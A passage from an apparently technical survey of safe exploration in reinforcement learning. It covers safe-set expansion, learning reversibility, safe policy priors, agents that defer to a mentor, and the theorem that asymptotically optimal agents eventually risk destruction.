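which gives 0.9. The true chance is 0.95, so the approximation doubles the risk, as Moldovan and Abbeel also observed in a grid test. It can make the agent too cautious but never too bold, provided that its belief is right. The agent first computes the best return plan from every cell and then the best exploration plan that respects the limit, and both calculations are fast enough to repeat after each step.

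They tested the method on a simulated rover in a Martian area of 2 by 1 kilometres. The rover could descend steep slopes but climb only gentle ones. Without a safety limit, it soon got stuck in a crater and reduced the entropy of its terrain model by only 3,214. The reduction was 7,680 with δ at 0.98 and 35,975 with δ at 0.70. With δ at 1, the rover could not explore at all. Some caution therefore helped the rover learn more, but it learned less when the risk was limited to 2% than when it was limited to 30%.

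The limit applies to each decision separately, so the risks can add up. If an agent took a new 2% risk at each of 35 decisions, its chance of avoiding every trap would be less than 50%. The method also depends on the agent's belief as much as AIXI does. An agent that wrongly gives a real trap a probability of 1% may walk into it.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) handles uncertainty by requiring a plan to satisfy the safety constraints in every model in a finite sampled set. The paper proves that this keeps the agent safe with high probability under regularity conditions, and reports tests on real robots.

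### Expanding a safe set

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, assume that the agent knows where every action leads but not which cells are safe. Each cell has a safety score, and the agent must never enter a cell whose score is below a threshold. It begins in a small set of cells that it knows to be safe, and it knows how quickly the score can change with distance. A high score in one cell therefore guarantees that nearby cells are safe too. The agent may enter a new cell only if

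1. the scores measured so far guarantee that the cell is safe,
2. the agent can reach it in one step from a cell already open to it, and
3. the agent can get back from there through cells that are certain to be safe.

An example grid has cells A1, B1 and C1 in the top row and A2, B2, C2 and D2 below. The threshold is 0, and the score changes by at most 1 per cell of distance. The agent can move both ways between neighbouring cells, except that the moves from B1 to C1 and from C2 to D2 are one-way drops. It starts in A1, and its measurements are exact.

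| Cell measured | Score | Cells now certain to be safe | Cells now open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1.2 | A2 and B1 (at least 0.2) | A2 and B1 |
| B1 | 1.5 | B2 and C1 (at least 0.5) | B2 |
| B2 | 1.3 | C2 (at least 0.3) | C2 and C1 |
| C2 | 1.4 | D2 (at least 0.4) | None |

After measuring B1, the agent knows that C1 is safe to stand on. It still doesn't enter, because the only way back is through C2, whose score could be as low as −0.5. Measuring B2 shows that C2 is safe, so the agent can then enter both C1 and C2. D2 is also safe, but the agent can never enter it because no path leads back.

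Suppose A2 contains a dispenser that gives a reward with probability 0.3, and D2 contains one that does so with probability 0.8. The agent never finds the better dispenser, so its regret grows by 0.5 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, its shortfall in A2 stays at 0.476, so it is not even weakly asymptotically optimal. Even if the agent knew about the better dispenser, the third condition would keep it out of D2, although it could stay there safely and would have no reason to leave. In the two-action problem, where both first actions are final, the same condition rules out both.

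Real measurements are noisy, so Turchetta and colleagues use a statistical model, a Gaussian process, to calculate a range for each cell's score, and rely on the lower end. They proved that, with high probability, the agent never enters an unsafe cell and eventually finds all the cells it can safely reach and leave, up to a chosen accuracy. In a simulation on Martian terrain, it explored over 80% of these cells in 525 rounds and kept out of a crater. A version without the return condition soon reached a place with no safe exit. The simulation used narrower ranges than the theorem requires, so the guarantee does not cover it, but it shows that the method can work with less caution.

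The time needed to update a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, replace it with a local average, which takes the same time to update however much data there is. In their test on Martian terrain, one-sixth of the grid was too steep. Their agent certified nearly three times as many safe states as an earlier algorithm based on Gaussian processes, and finished exploring in 0.79 seconds instead of 10.73. It never broke the safety constraint, while the earlier algorithm did so once. The method still needs a safe starting set, a map of moves and a known limit on how fast the score changes. Its guarantee of near-optimal reward applies only within the safe region from which the agent can return, so an agent that missed the dispenser in D2 could still satisfy the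 guarantee.

*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends the return condition to moves with random outcomes. The agent must be able to stay among the safe cells despite the randomness and have a way back, however long.

### Learning which actions the agent can undo

If no map of moves is available, the agent can try to learn from experience which actions are irreversible. In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) define an action's reversibility as the highest probability, under any policy, of returning to the state in which the agent took it. Calculating this would require a search for the best way back, so they train a neural network on the easier task of predicting which of two observations from the same run came first. *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, 2021) gives the example of a dropped glass, which is always on the table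 before it is shattered on the floor. A rubber ball, however, bounces back up, so either position may come first. If the network is very confident about the order, the agent treats the action as irreversible.

This estimate depends on how the agent behaved when it collected the data. Grinsztajn and colleagues proved that an exact estimate is at least half the probability that the agent's own policy leads back. An estimate of 0.05 therefore means that this policy returns at most 10% of the time, but another policy might return every time. They show a position in the puzzle game Sokoban in which the player needs at least 17 moves to undo a push. If an agent takes each action with a probability of at least 0.02, their theorem rules out a 17-step way back only when the estimate is below 7 × 10⁻³⁰, which is too small for any neural network to measure.

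The agent can use the estimates to block irreversible actions or to penalise them. In a small world with a path and a lawn, an agent that blocked them learned to reach its goal without ever stepping on the grass. But the network had learned from the runs of a random agent, which had stepped on the grass. The method needs no map or safe set, but it does need records of irreversible events. If such an event would end the agent's prospects, the records have to come from a simulator or from other agents.

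Blocking irreversible actions can also make a task impossible. Ferret estimates that about half of all Sokoban levels require at least one irreversible push. When the agent was penalized for these actions instead of blocked from taking them, it solved virtually all of the 1,000 test levels. But with a penalty, a large enough expected reward can still outweigh the danger, as it can for AIXI.

Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, object that the network may learn the habits of a particular agent rather than the rules of the environment. They record how often the agent returns to the same state within a fixed number of steps after each action. They also put the agent back in its previous state when an action turns out much worse than expected. Together, the two methods reduced falls in a cliff-walking task by more than 99.8%, and in their tests the rollback was the critical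 component. Rollback works only where something can restore the previous state, so the result depends on the same kind of help as a reset.

### Starting from a safe policy

A designer can also give the agent a complete policy that is already safe. Researchers usually study this in constrained Markov decision processes, where actions have costs as well as rewards and the expected total cost must stay within a budget. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the agent knows one policy with an expected cost below the budget. The agent follows this policy until it has enough data to evaluate others. It then considers only policies that stay within the budget under a pessimistic estimate of cost, and picks the one with the highest optimistic estimate of reward.

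With high probability, every policy the agent uses stays within the budget, and after K episodes its regret is at most of order

√K / (budget − cost of the safe policy),

leaving out factors for the size of the problem. With a budget of 10, a safe policy that costs 8 gives a bound three times as high as one that costs 4, because it leaves less room for experiments. The budget limits only the expected cost, so an accident can still happen in a particular episode. The agent then starts afresh in the next one.

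In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) let the agent experiment within an episode and return to a safe policy before it exceeds a cost budget. At each step, the agent adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the next action and then following the safe policy. If the total reaches the budget, the safe policy takes over. They tested this on a remote-controlled race car that had to avoid three tyres, with a safe policy that came from a simulator. The car learned to earn about twice as much reward as that policy and satisfied the constraint throughout training. The safe policy has to remain safe in every environment that the agent initially considers plausible. The method also relies on resets between episodes, and Wendl and colleagues describe learning from a single run without resets as a crucial problem for future work.

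*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) restricts exploration more. The agent learns only from experience collected by a policy that stays within a known safe set, so it gets better at acting within that set but does not explore beyond it.

### When no state ever recurs

Most of these methods need states that the agent can recognise and revisit. In the general setting of AIXI, the agent's situation is its whole history, which gets longer at every step, so the agent can never return to an earlier situation. Moldovan and Abbeel's return probability would be zero after any step, even for an agent that stood still. If every observation included the time, the network of Grinsztajn and colleagues could always order two observations correctly, and it would mark every action as irreversible.

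Safe-set methods need a list of states, a map of moves and a measure of distance, and a general environment provides none of these. Cohen and colleagues note that exploration strategies based on upper confidence bounds, which safe-set methods also use, have no obvious extension to environments that may have infinitely many states.

Plaut and colleagues expect that a real-world agent will never see exactly the same state twice, and they let it transfer knowledge between similar states. The same idea could relax the return condition, requiring the agent only to reach a state similar to an earlier one. But someone has to decide which differences matter. If the measure of similarity left out the colour of the ground, an agent that had ruined the lawn would count as having returned to its starting point.

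The recoverability conditions in the previous section avoid this problem by comparing value instead of states. An agent could likewise refuse any step that might permanently lower the best value it can attain. But it would have to estimate that value with its Bayes mixture, and for an action it has never tried, the estimate may depend almost entirely on the prior.

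## Asking a mentor instead of trying dangerous actions

An agent that has never taken an action can still learn about it from someone who knows what it does. No agent can solve the two-action problem by itself, however much computing power it has. But a mentor who knows the true environment picks "left" in A and "right" in B, so an agent that asks the mentor one question before acting loses nothing in either.

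### The case for a mentor

Kosoy argues that no algorithm can avoid traps without prior knowledge of its environment, but that people already have this knowledge for any task they can perform. The difficulty is getting it into the agent. Much of what a surgeon knows, for example, is complex and partly intuitive, which makes it hard to write down as a formal specification. An expert who acts when the agent asks can pass on this knowledge without putting it into words. Kosoy has in mind tasks such as surgery, rescue work or controlling a spaceship, where a fatal mistake is unacceptable and no simulator reproduces every detail.

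People learn about danger in a similar way. Cohen and colleagues point out that parents spend years keeping a child's surroundings nearly free of traps. The child may break an arm but is unlikely to break its neck, and by the time it is on its own it should know which risks to avoid. Some dangerous jobs already have a supervisor, and Plaut and colleagues mention a doctor who oversees an AI surgeon and a backup driver in a self-driving car.

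The simplest way for an agent to use a mentor is to copy only actions it has seen the mentor take in the same state. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, explain why this works only in simple environments. In a complex one, states hardly ever recur, and an action that was safe before may no longer be. Asking at every step would work anywhere, but it would take up all of the mentor's time, and the agent could never do better than the mentor. The agents below therefore need a rule for when to ask. The aim is for them to earn at least about as much reward as the mentor while asking less and less often.

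### Delegative reinforcement learning

Kosoy studies Markov decision processes with finitely many states. Besides its ordinary actions, the agent can delegate a step. The adviser then acts in its place, and the agent sees which action the adviser chose and what followed. The adviser must meet two conditions in every state:

1. It never takes an action that lowers the reward attainable in the long run, so it never enters a trap.
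2. It takes an action that is optimal in the long run with a probability of more than ε.

Such an adviser can still perform badly. If every action in an environment is safe, an adviser who chooses actions at random still qualifies, provided that ε is small enough. Delegating every step to this adviser would give the agent large regret, so the agent has to learn for itself which safe actions are good.

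The agent starts with N hypotheses. Each one combines a possible environment with the way the adviser would behave in it. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. At the start of each interval of T steps, the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its beliefs, as in Thompson sampling, and adopts the policy that is best in the long run if that hypothesis is true.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the agent takes it. Otherwise it delegates the step.
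3. After each step, it updates its beliefs and discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

If the agent discards the hypothesis it is following, then for the rest of the interval it takes any action that passes the check, and delegates when no action passes.

Suppose a corridor ends in two doors, one of which leads to a trap. Under the first hypothesis, the trap is on the left and the adviser always goes right. Under the second, the trap is on the right and the adviser always goes left. Neither door passes the check, so the agent delegates to the adviser. The adviser goes right, which refutes the second hypothesis, so the agent learns that the trap is on the left without anyone opening that door.

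The threshold η trades off the number of delegations against the risk of discarding the true hypothesis. When the agent delegates because an action has failed the check, hypotheses with a combined weight of at least η imply that the adviser would never take that action, so the adviser's choice is informative. Kosoy shows that the agent gains information of at least order ηε each time and can gain at most ln N in total. The expected number of delegations is therefore of order ln N / (ηε). With ten hypotheses, η = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, this is about 2,300. The probability of discarding the true hypothesis, after which the check no longer protects the agent, is up to η(N − 1), or 9%. Lowering η to 0.001 reduces this to 0.9% but raises the number of delegations to about 23,000.

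Kosoy measures regret as the difference between the value of the best policy and that of the agent's policy at the start. With the best choice of η and T, this regret is of order (1 − γ)^(1/4) and the number of delegations is of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4). At γ = 0.9999, most of the future's weight lies in the next few tens of thousands of steps. If we ignore constant factors, the agent then loses a tenth of the maximum value and delegates ten times. Reducing the regret to 0.01 requires γ = 0.99999999, which makes the horizon 10,000 times as long and raises the number of delegations to 100.

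However, the regret bound also grows with the number of hypotheses N, roughly as N^(3/2). With five actions and ε at 0.1, the formula multiplies the 0.1 by at least 5 for two hypotheses and by about 2,900 for a hundred. With a hundred hypotheses, the bound is uninformative at γ = 0.9999, because regret on this scale can't exceed 1. The designer also has to choose the agent's settings for a particular γ and adjust them whenever the agent needs to plan further ahead.

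Kosoy's guarantee is nevertheless the strongest kind that a mentor has made possible. It compares the agent with the best policy from the start, so all the reward lost by falling into a trap counts against the agent, and it doesn't require the mentor to be any good at earning reward.

### Mentee

Cohen and colleagues allow any computable environment and do not require a list of its states. Their agent, Mentee, starts with beliefs about the environment and about the mentor's policy, which must belong to some countable set of candidates. Whenever Mentee acts for itself, it follows the Bayes-optimal policy, as AIXI does, and it leaves all deliberate exploration to the mentor.

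To decide whether to defer, Mentee estimates how much it would learn, about both the environment and the mentor, if the mentor took over for m steps. It does this for every length m and, like Inq, includes the estimates from up to m − 1 steps earlier. Each estimate adds

1/(m²(m + 1)) × the smaller of 1 and (η/m) × the expected information gain

to the probability of deferring, where η is now a constant that sets how readily Mentee asks. These terms never add up to more than 1. Inq uses a similar formula, but it looks for the most informative plan wherever that plan leads. Mentee counts only what it would learn by letting the mentor act. If it is certain that the mentor will avoid a cell, its ignorance about that cell gives it no reason to defer.

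Mentee expects to learn less each time an experience is repeated. Suppose the mentor is about to press a button that gives a reward with an unknown probability, and Mentee initially considers all probabilities equally likely. The expected information gain from the first press is 0.28 bits. After ten presses, half of them rewarded, the expected gain from the next is 0.058 bits, and after a hundred it is 0.007 bits. With η = 1, the one-step term adds half of each gain to the probability of deferring, which amounts to 14 percentage points at first, then 2.9 and finally 0.35.

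Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of deferring tends to zero. As with Inq's exploration, this is because the agent has only a finite amount to learn. The proof does not imply that the probability falls quickly. In a maze with 100 equally likely dispenser cells and ten equally likely mentor policies, the true combination starts with a weight of 1/1,000, so Mentee has 9.97 bits to learn. With η = 1, the proof guarantees only that the one-step term is 0.1 or higher on at most about 498,000 steps on average.

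The second theorem is that, if the effective horizon is bounded, the value of Mentee's policy eventually matches or exceeds the value of the mentor's. Once Mentee has almost nothing left to learn by deferring, it can accurately predict what would happen if the mentor took over. It can also predict the results of its own policy, because it constantly observes them. Mentee chooses the policy with the highest value in its mixture, so it would switch to the mentor's policy if that were clearly better.

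The theorem is a version of asymptotic optimality that compares Mentee with the mentor instead of the best policy, so it also holds if Mentee is already in a trap. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only Mentee's exploration is safe, and that poor generalisation could still lead it to destruction while it exploits what it knows.

The search for a better dispenser in the first section shows how. With an even chance that the dispenser exists, the trip was worth (1 − q) × 0.428, where q is the probability of a trap on the way, and staying was worth 0.3. Suppose the route does contain a trap, but Mentee puts q at only 0.1. It then values the trip at 0.385, so it sets out unless it happens to defer to the mentor. The mentor knows about the trap and never goes that way, but Mentee doesn't infer from the mentor's behaviour that the route is dangerous, because its beliefs about the mentor and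 the environment are independent. Kosoy's agent could infer this, because each of its hypotheses connects the environment with the adviser's behaviour.

### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter make the agent more cautious when it acts for itself. The agent takes candidate environments in order from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a level β, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case performance across these environments.

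In the same maze, the agent gives a weight of 45% to a safe route with a better dispenser at the end, 45% to a safe route with nothing at the end, and 10% to a trap. Setting out is worth 0.654, 0.201 and 0 in the three cases. The weighted average is 0.385, so Mentee goes. The pessimistic agent stays when β is 0.95, because it must include the trap and the worst-case value of setting out is then 0. It also stays when β is 0.85, which excludes the trap, because setting out is worth only 0.201 if there is nothing at the end. Pessimism therefore prevents harmless experiments as well as fatal ones, and the agent needs a mentor to show it anything new.

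To decide whether to ask, the agent draws an environment and a possible mentor policy from its beliefs and calculates the policy's value in that environment. It asks if that value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, such as a number between 0 and 2. Suppose the agent is sure that the mentor would go to the far cell. In 45% of draws, going there is worth 0.654, which is 0.354 more than staying. The margin is smaller than 0.354 in 17.7% of cases, so the agent asks at about 8% of steps. It also asks whenever every option has a worst-case value of zero.

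Like Mentee, the pessimistic agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor would from the same position, and its probability of asking tends to zero. This requires the true rewards to always stay above some positive minimum, even though the agent must consider a reward of zero possible.

Cohen and Hutter's main safety result concerns events that have never happened. For any such event E, the probability that the agent will ever be the first to cause it without the mentor choosing the action is at most

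(1 − β) / (c × w).

Here w is the starting weight of the true environment. The proof uses an imaginary environment that behaves like the true one until E happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. Its starting weight divided by w is c. Until E happens, no observation can distinguish the two, so the imaginary environment keeps c times the weight of the true one. If β is high enough, the agent therefore always counts the imaginary environment as plausible, and causing E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either finds something better to do or asks the mentor. The argument can fail only if the weight of the true environment falls too far, and the chance that it ever falls to 1/k of its starting value is at most 1/k.

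As with the dogmatic prior, which tied AIXI to a pointless policy, a hell that no evidence could refute restricts what the agent does, but here it only keeps the agent from doing what nobody has done before. The great advantage is that designers don't have to describe the catastrophe they fear, or even be able to recognise it straight away. The event only has to be simple enough for one of the agent's candidate environments to detect. If the mentor never causes it, it will probably never happen.

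But the bound requires extreme pessimism. Suppose w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, as for an event that takes ten extra bits to describe if each bit halves the weight. Then β has to be 0.9999999 to limit the probability of causing E to 1%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the agent has better beliefs when it starts acting. If this raised w to 0.5, a β of 0.999995 would be enough. A more complicated event has a smaller c, so designers who can't say which catastrophe worries them can't be sure that their β is high enough.

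The theorem applies to welcome events too, so an agent with a β this high would refuse to be the first to use a new medicine. Cohen and Hutter mention experiments by Chris Gaskett in 2003, in which planning for the absolute worst case did more harm than good. A lower β would avoid this but weaken the guarantee. They describe their agent as an idealisation that could be computed only for very simple sets of candidate environments.

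### When chances of survival multiply

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does not use Bayesian beliefs, which are usually too hard to compute. In its model, the agent receives an input at each step and chooses an action. The payoff is the probability of getting through the step without a catastrophe, given that there has been none so far. The probability of surviving every step is the product of these payoffs, so a payoff of 0.999 per step gives a survival probability of only 0.37 over 1,000 steps and about 1 in 22,000 over 10,000 steps.

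Sublinear regret is not enough to make catastrophe unlikely. Suppose an agent makes √T mistakes in T steps and each carries a 1% risk of catastrophe. In 10,000 steps it makes 100 mistakes. The average loss per step is 0.0001, but the probability of survival is 0.37. In a million steps the average loss falls to 0.00001, and the probability of survival falls to 1 in 23,000. Plaut and colleagues therefore define regret as the mentor's probability of surviving all T steps minus the agent's. They require both this difference and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor for help to tend to zero as T grows.

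The agent never sees its payoffs, since a driver can see whether there was a crash but not how likely one was. It learns only from the actions that the mentor shows it. To use them elsewhere, it relies on an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalisation. If the agent faces input x and copies what the mentor did for another input x′, its payoff differs from that of the mentor's choice for x by at most

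L × the distance between x and x′,

where L is a fixed number. Advice from a nearby case is almost as good as advice on the case itself.

Even with this assumption, an agent that asks on a share of steps that shrinks toward zero can face almost certain catastrophe. In their proof, Plaut and colleagues use random inputs between 0 and 1 and divide this range into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and learning which is which in one section doesn't help in the next. With a million steps, 10,000 sections and L equal to 1, the risk from a wrong action averages 1 in 40,000. If the agent asks 1,000 questions, it has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. It is then wrong about 450,000 times, and its probability of survival is about 1 in 77,000, whereas the mentor would be certain to survive.

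The mentor's policy in this example is too irregular to learn. Plaut and colleagues prove a positive result for policies from a class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. One measure of a class's learnability is its VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every pattern of two actions. Threshold rules, such as "operate if the spot is larger than some size", have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule operates on the smaller of two spots but not the larger. The policies in the impossibility proof have a VC dimension equal to the number of sections, which grows without limit.

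A finite VC dimension is enough for the class if the inputs come from distributions that are not too concentrated. If an adversary can choose each input freely, the class needs a finite Littlestone dimension, which limits the number of mistakes the adversary can force on the best possible learner. Threshold rules have a finite VC dimension but an infinite Littlestone dimension.

The algorithm limits the number of mistakes with Hedge, a standard method that gives every candidate policy a weight and follows one drawn at random according to the weights. At randomly chosen steps, the agent asks the mentor and reduces the weight of the policies that would have acted differently. Before taking an action, the agent also checks how far the current input is from the earlier inputs for which the mentor demonstrated that action. If none is close enough, it asks the mentor, which limits the harm a mistake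 can do.

If the input has n dimensions, regret falls as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. For a one-dimensional input and a million steps, the formulas give a regret of 0.01 and 100,000 questions, or one question for every ten steps.

### From survival to reward

An agent that aims only to survive may earn very little reward. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, by Plaut and colleagues, extends the method to environments with rewards, infinitely many states, irreversible steps and no resets. Its regret compares two separate runs from the same starting point, one by the mentor and one by the agent. If the mentor goes to heaven and the agent to hell, the agent loses 1 at every later step, so this regret counts traps, unlike Cohen and colleagues' guarantee for Mentee.

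The proof turns a learner for a harmless problem into an agent for a dangerous one, in three steps called reductions.

The method starts with an algorithm that predicts the mentor's actions and receives the correct action after every step. The algorithm also works if it asks only at random steps, but it makes proportionally more mistakes the less often it asks. If the policy class has a Littlestone dimension of 5 and the agent asks about 10,000 times in a million steps, it makes at most 500 mistakes on average.

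The agent now also asks the mentor when a state is unfamiliar, meaning that the nearest relevant example is more than a distance r away. If L = 1 and r = 0.0001, each mistake lowers the probability of survival by at most 0.0001, and 500 mistakes lower it by at most 0.05. With two actions, about 20,000 extra questions are enough to cover a one-dimensional range of length 1 this finely. In two dimensions, it takes about 200 million, which is more than the number of steps.

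The last reduction counts lost opportunities as catastrophes and leaves the algorithm unchanged. The agent never looks at its payoffs, so the survival guarantee holds for every possible payoff function at once. Plaut and colleagues can therefore choose payoffs that represent the risk of ending up in worse states than the mentor would. If the total loss is at most R for all such functions, the agent's expected reward falls short of the mentor's by at most about R at each step, and its regret is at most (T + 1) × R. Since R tends to zero as T grows, the average regret does too.

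In the final result, regret and the number of questions both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), again ignoring constants and logarithms. For the average regret and the share of steps with questions to fall to 0.1, the agent needs 10,000 steps in one dimension, a million in two and 10²² in ten. It needs this many because it has to cover the space with examples, not because of the danger. According to Plaut and colleagues, Ortner and Ryabko found the same exponent in 2012 for infinite-state environments in which every mistake can be undone. Plaut and colleagues expect that collecting examples beforehand would help considerably.

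Whether local generalisation holds depends on how the agent measures distance. Plaut and colleagues give the example of X-rays, where a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, size alone would be a misleading measure, and the agent would have to treat the two spots as very different. The agent must be able to tell how far a state is from its nearest earlier example, though it does not need to know L or have a full description of the relevant features. The theorem assumes the agent does this perfectly, and Plaut and colleagues describe reliable detection of unfamiliar inputs as a major open problem.

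In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (2019), Maillard, Mann and colleagues offer a different form of help, in which the learner can request trial runs from its current state. Plaut and colleagues note that both the method's regret bound and the number of runs are linear in the worst case.

### Comparing the assumptions

| Agent | Environment | Mentor | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
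| Delegative agent | Finitely many states and hypotheses | Never enters a trap, and sometimes acts optimally in every state | Close to the best policy from the start |
| Mentee | Any computable environment | Any policy in a countable set | At least the mentor's value from the agent's present position |
| Pessimistic agent | Any environment in a countable set, with rewards above a positive minimum | Any policy in a countable set | The same, and probably no unprecedented events without the mentor |
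| Survival agent | Inputs with local generalisation | A policy from a learnable class | Nearly the mentor's probability of survival |
| Extension to rewards | Infinitely many visible states with local generalisation | A policy from a learnable class | Nearly the mentor's average reward from the start |

The agents that work in the widest range of environments have the weakest guarantees on reward. Only the delegative agent is guaranteed to approach the best policy, and it requires the most from its adviser.

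### Mentors who make mistakes

In all these results except Kosoy's, the mentor may be unsafe, but then the guarantee offers little protection. If the mentor survives each step with probability 0.999, an agent that matches the mentor perfectly has a 63% chance of a catastrophe within 1,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues say that any high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to abandon an application that lacks one.

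A tiny probability of error does more damage to results that depend on what the mentor *never* does. Kosoy's agent checks whether the adviser might take an action, however rarely. If the adviser presses the wrong button once in a million times, and the agent's hypotheses account for such slips, the wrong button passes the check and the agent may press it without asking. Cohen and Hutter prove that, as β approaches 1, it becomes almost certain that the pessimistic agent never takes an action its mentor would never take. But if the mentor is a person who could make any mistake with some small probability, this guarantee rules out no mistakes. The bound on unprecedented events doesn't have this weakness, because it still applies to everything that has not yet happened.

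The mentor must also cope with situations it would not have entered itself. A pilot may have a perfect record only because they have never flown into a storm, and may be of little help to an agent that asks for advice in the middle of one. Formally, the mentor is a policy that gives an action for every history. If those actions are bad in situations that only the agent reaches, Mentee can satisfy its guarantee by doing equally badly there. Kosoy's conditions exclude this by requiring good judgement in every state, which is a demanding requirement for a human mentor.

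Cohen and colleagues discuss whether the mentor should act for the agent or only watch and block dangerous actions. They consider blocking better if the mentor can recognise the danger in time, because it interferes least with an otherwise successful agent. But in a complex environment, the mentor may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is too complicated and unfamiliar to try, and may not recognise the danger when the agent begins it. Having the mentor act can then be safe even when the same mentor, if only watching, might let the agent go ahead.

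An agent that is confidently wrong may not ask its mentor. If Mentee assigns a probability of only 0.001 to a trap on its route, the expected information from finding out is at most 0.011 bits. With η at 1, this adds less than 0.6% to its one-step probability of deferring, so it will probably walk into the trap before it asks. The pessimistic agent also ignores the trap unless β is above 0.999. The distance check of Plaut and colleagues doesn't depend on the agent's confidence, but it fails if the trap looks like a familiar corridor.

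All these models assume that the mentor is always available and responds within the same step, which may be unrealistic for a car at high speed. The probability that Mentee or the pessimistic agent defers to the mentor tends to zero, but no theorem gives a time after which the mentor can leave. Plaut and colleagues suggest that future agents could learn caution from bad experiences that are not catastrophic, much as people become more careful about food after food poisoning.

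### Doing better than the mentor

Kosoy's agent can perform far better than its adviser, because the adviser only has to act optimally now and then. With five actions to choose from, the regret bound is only about 5 times larger if the adviser acts optimally once in 10,000 times instead of once in ten.

The other agents have no general guarantee of surpassing the mentor. Cohen and Hutter give one case in which the pessimistic agent does. The mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between "heads", which gives a reward of 1, and "tails", which gives ½. However high β is, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, so it earns more than the mentor's average of 0.75. Cohen and Hutter also argue informally that people often miss patterns that their own observations make 99% certain, and that a 99% pessimistic agent could exploit those patterns. Mentee earned more than its mentor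 in a small maze with traps.

Plaut and colleagues' agents learn only from the mentor's actions, not from their own rewards. They cannot discover that another action would yield more reward, so they can surpass the mentor only by accident.

Suppose the mentor always stays at a dispenser that gives a reward with probability 0.3 and has never visited the one that does so with probability 0.8. This mentor is perfectly safe but fails Kosoy's second condition, because it never takes the first step towards the better dispenser. The other guarantees still hold if the agent stays at the mentor's dispenser forever, even though it earns on average 0.5 less per step than the best policy. Cohen and Hutter know of only one stronger formal guarantee for general environments, asymptotic optimality, and an agent that achieves it must explore too much to be safe.

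## Does enough exploration end in the agent's destruction?

Asymptotic optimality is a guarantee about every computable environment, so an agent that has it can't dismiss any behaviour as pointless, however dangerous. Leike (2016) argued informally that such an agent has to explore every trap, because there might be treasure inside, so it either gets caught or is not asymptotically optimal. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved a general version of this. Researchers disagree about what a designer should conclude from the proof, though few dispute it.

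### The theorem

In a hypothetical maze, the best dispenser gives a reward with probability 0.8 and has a ledge beside it. Each time the agent steps onto the ledge, it has a 1% chance of falling into a trap. Otherwise nothing happens, and it can step back. An agent that knew this would never step onto the ledge, but a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will keep doing so until it falls.

The general statement needs a few definitions. An event is a set of infinite histories, such as all those in which the agent falls at some point. A context is a set of finite histories, such as all those that end with the agent on the dispenser, and it is decidable if a program can tell whether the current history belongs to it. An event is accessible infinitely often if there are a decidable context, a computable deterministic policy, a number of steps k and a probability ε above zero such that

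1. the context occurs infinitely often, and
2. following the policy for k steps from that context causes the event with probability at least ε, independently each time.

For the ledge, the context is "on the dispenser", the policy is "step onto the ledge", k is 1 and ε is 0.01. If no such combination exists, the event becomes inaccessible.

Cohen and colleagues also assume that, in the true environment, the agent's value never gets arbitrarily close to 1, whatever the agent does (the *No Heaven Assumption*). Individual rewards of 1 may still recur forever. For example, if rewards alternate between 1 and 0, the value stays near ½ with a discount factor of 0.99. In the maze with the ledge, the value never exceeds 0.8.

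Under this assumption, if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, then any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. If the event is the agent's destruction, then the agent is eventually either destroyed or *incapacitated*. Cohen and colleagues use "incapacitated" to mean only that destruction has become inaccessible.

They leave the meaning of "destroyed" open because the theorem holds for every event. It could mean that all future rewards are 0, or that future percepts no longer depend on the agent's actions. For sceptics, they add a definition based on the reader's judgement. In principle, a probability distribution could describe how the reader's brain answers questions. The agent counts as destroyed if, at some point, this reader, shown its history, would have a probability above 0.9 of saying that it seems to have been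 destroyed.

### Why the agent must try everything

The main step in the proof is the *Try Everything Lemma*. For any computable deterministic policy, any decidable context that occurs infinitely often and any number of steps m, a strongly optimal agent will, with probability 1, follow the policy for m steps from that context infinitely often.

Suppose, to the contrary, that the agent steps onto the ledge seven times, survives, and then stays on the dispenser for good. Now imagine a second environment identical to the true one until the agent steps onto the ledge for the eighth time, with every reward equal to 1 from then on. The second environment is computable, because its program can be built from the true environment's program and a counter.

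If the agent never took the eighth step, its history would be the same in both environments. In the second, it would always be one step away from a value of 1 but get only 0.8. This permanent shortfall of 0.2 contradicts the guarantee that the agent is strongly optimal in every computable environment, so it must take the eighth step. The same argument applies to every later step, so the visits never end as long as the agent survives.

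The proof uses the No Heaven Assumption here. If the dispenser already gave a reward of 1 at every step, the agent would lose nothing by ignoring the imagined heaven.

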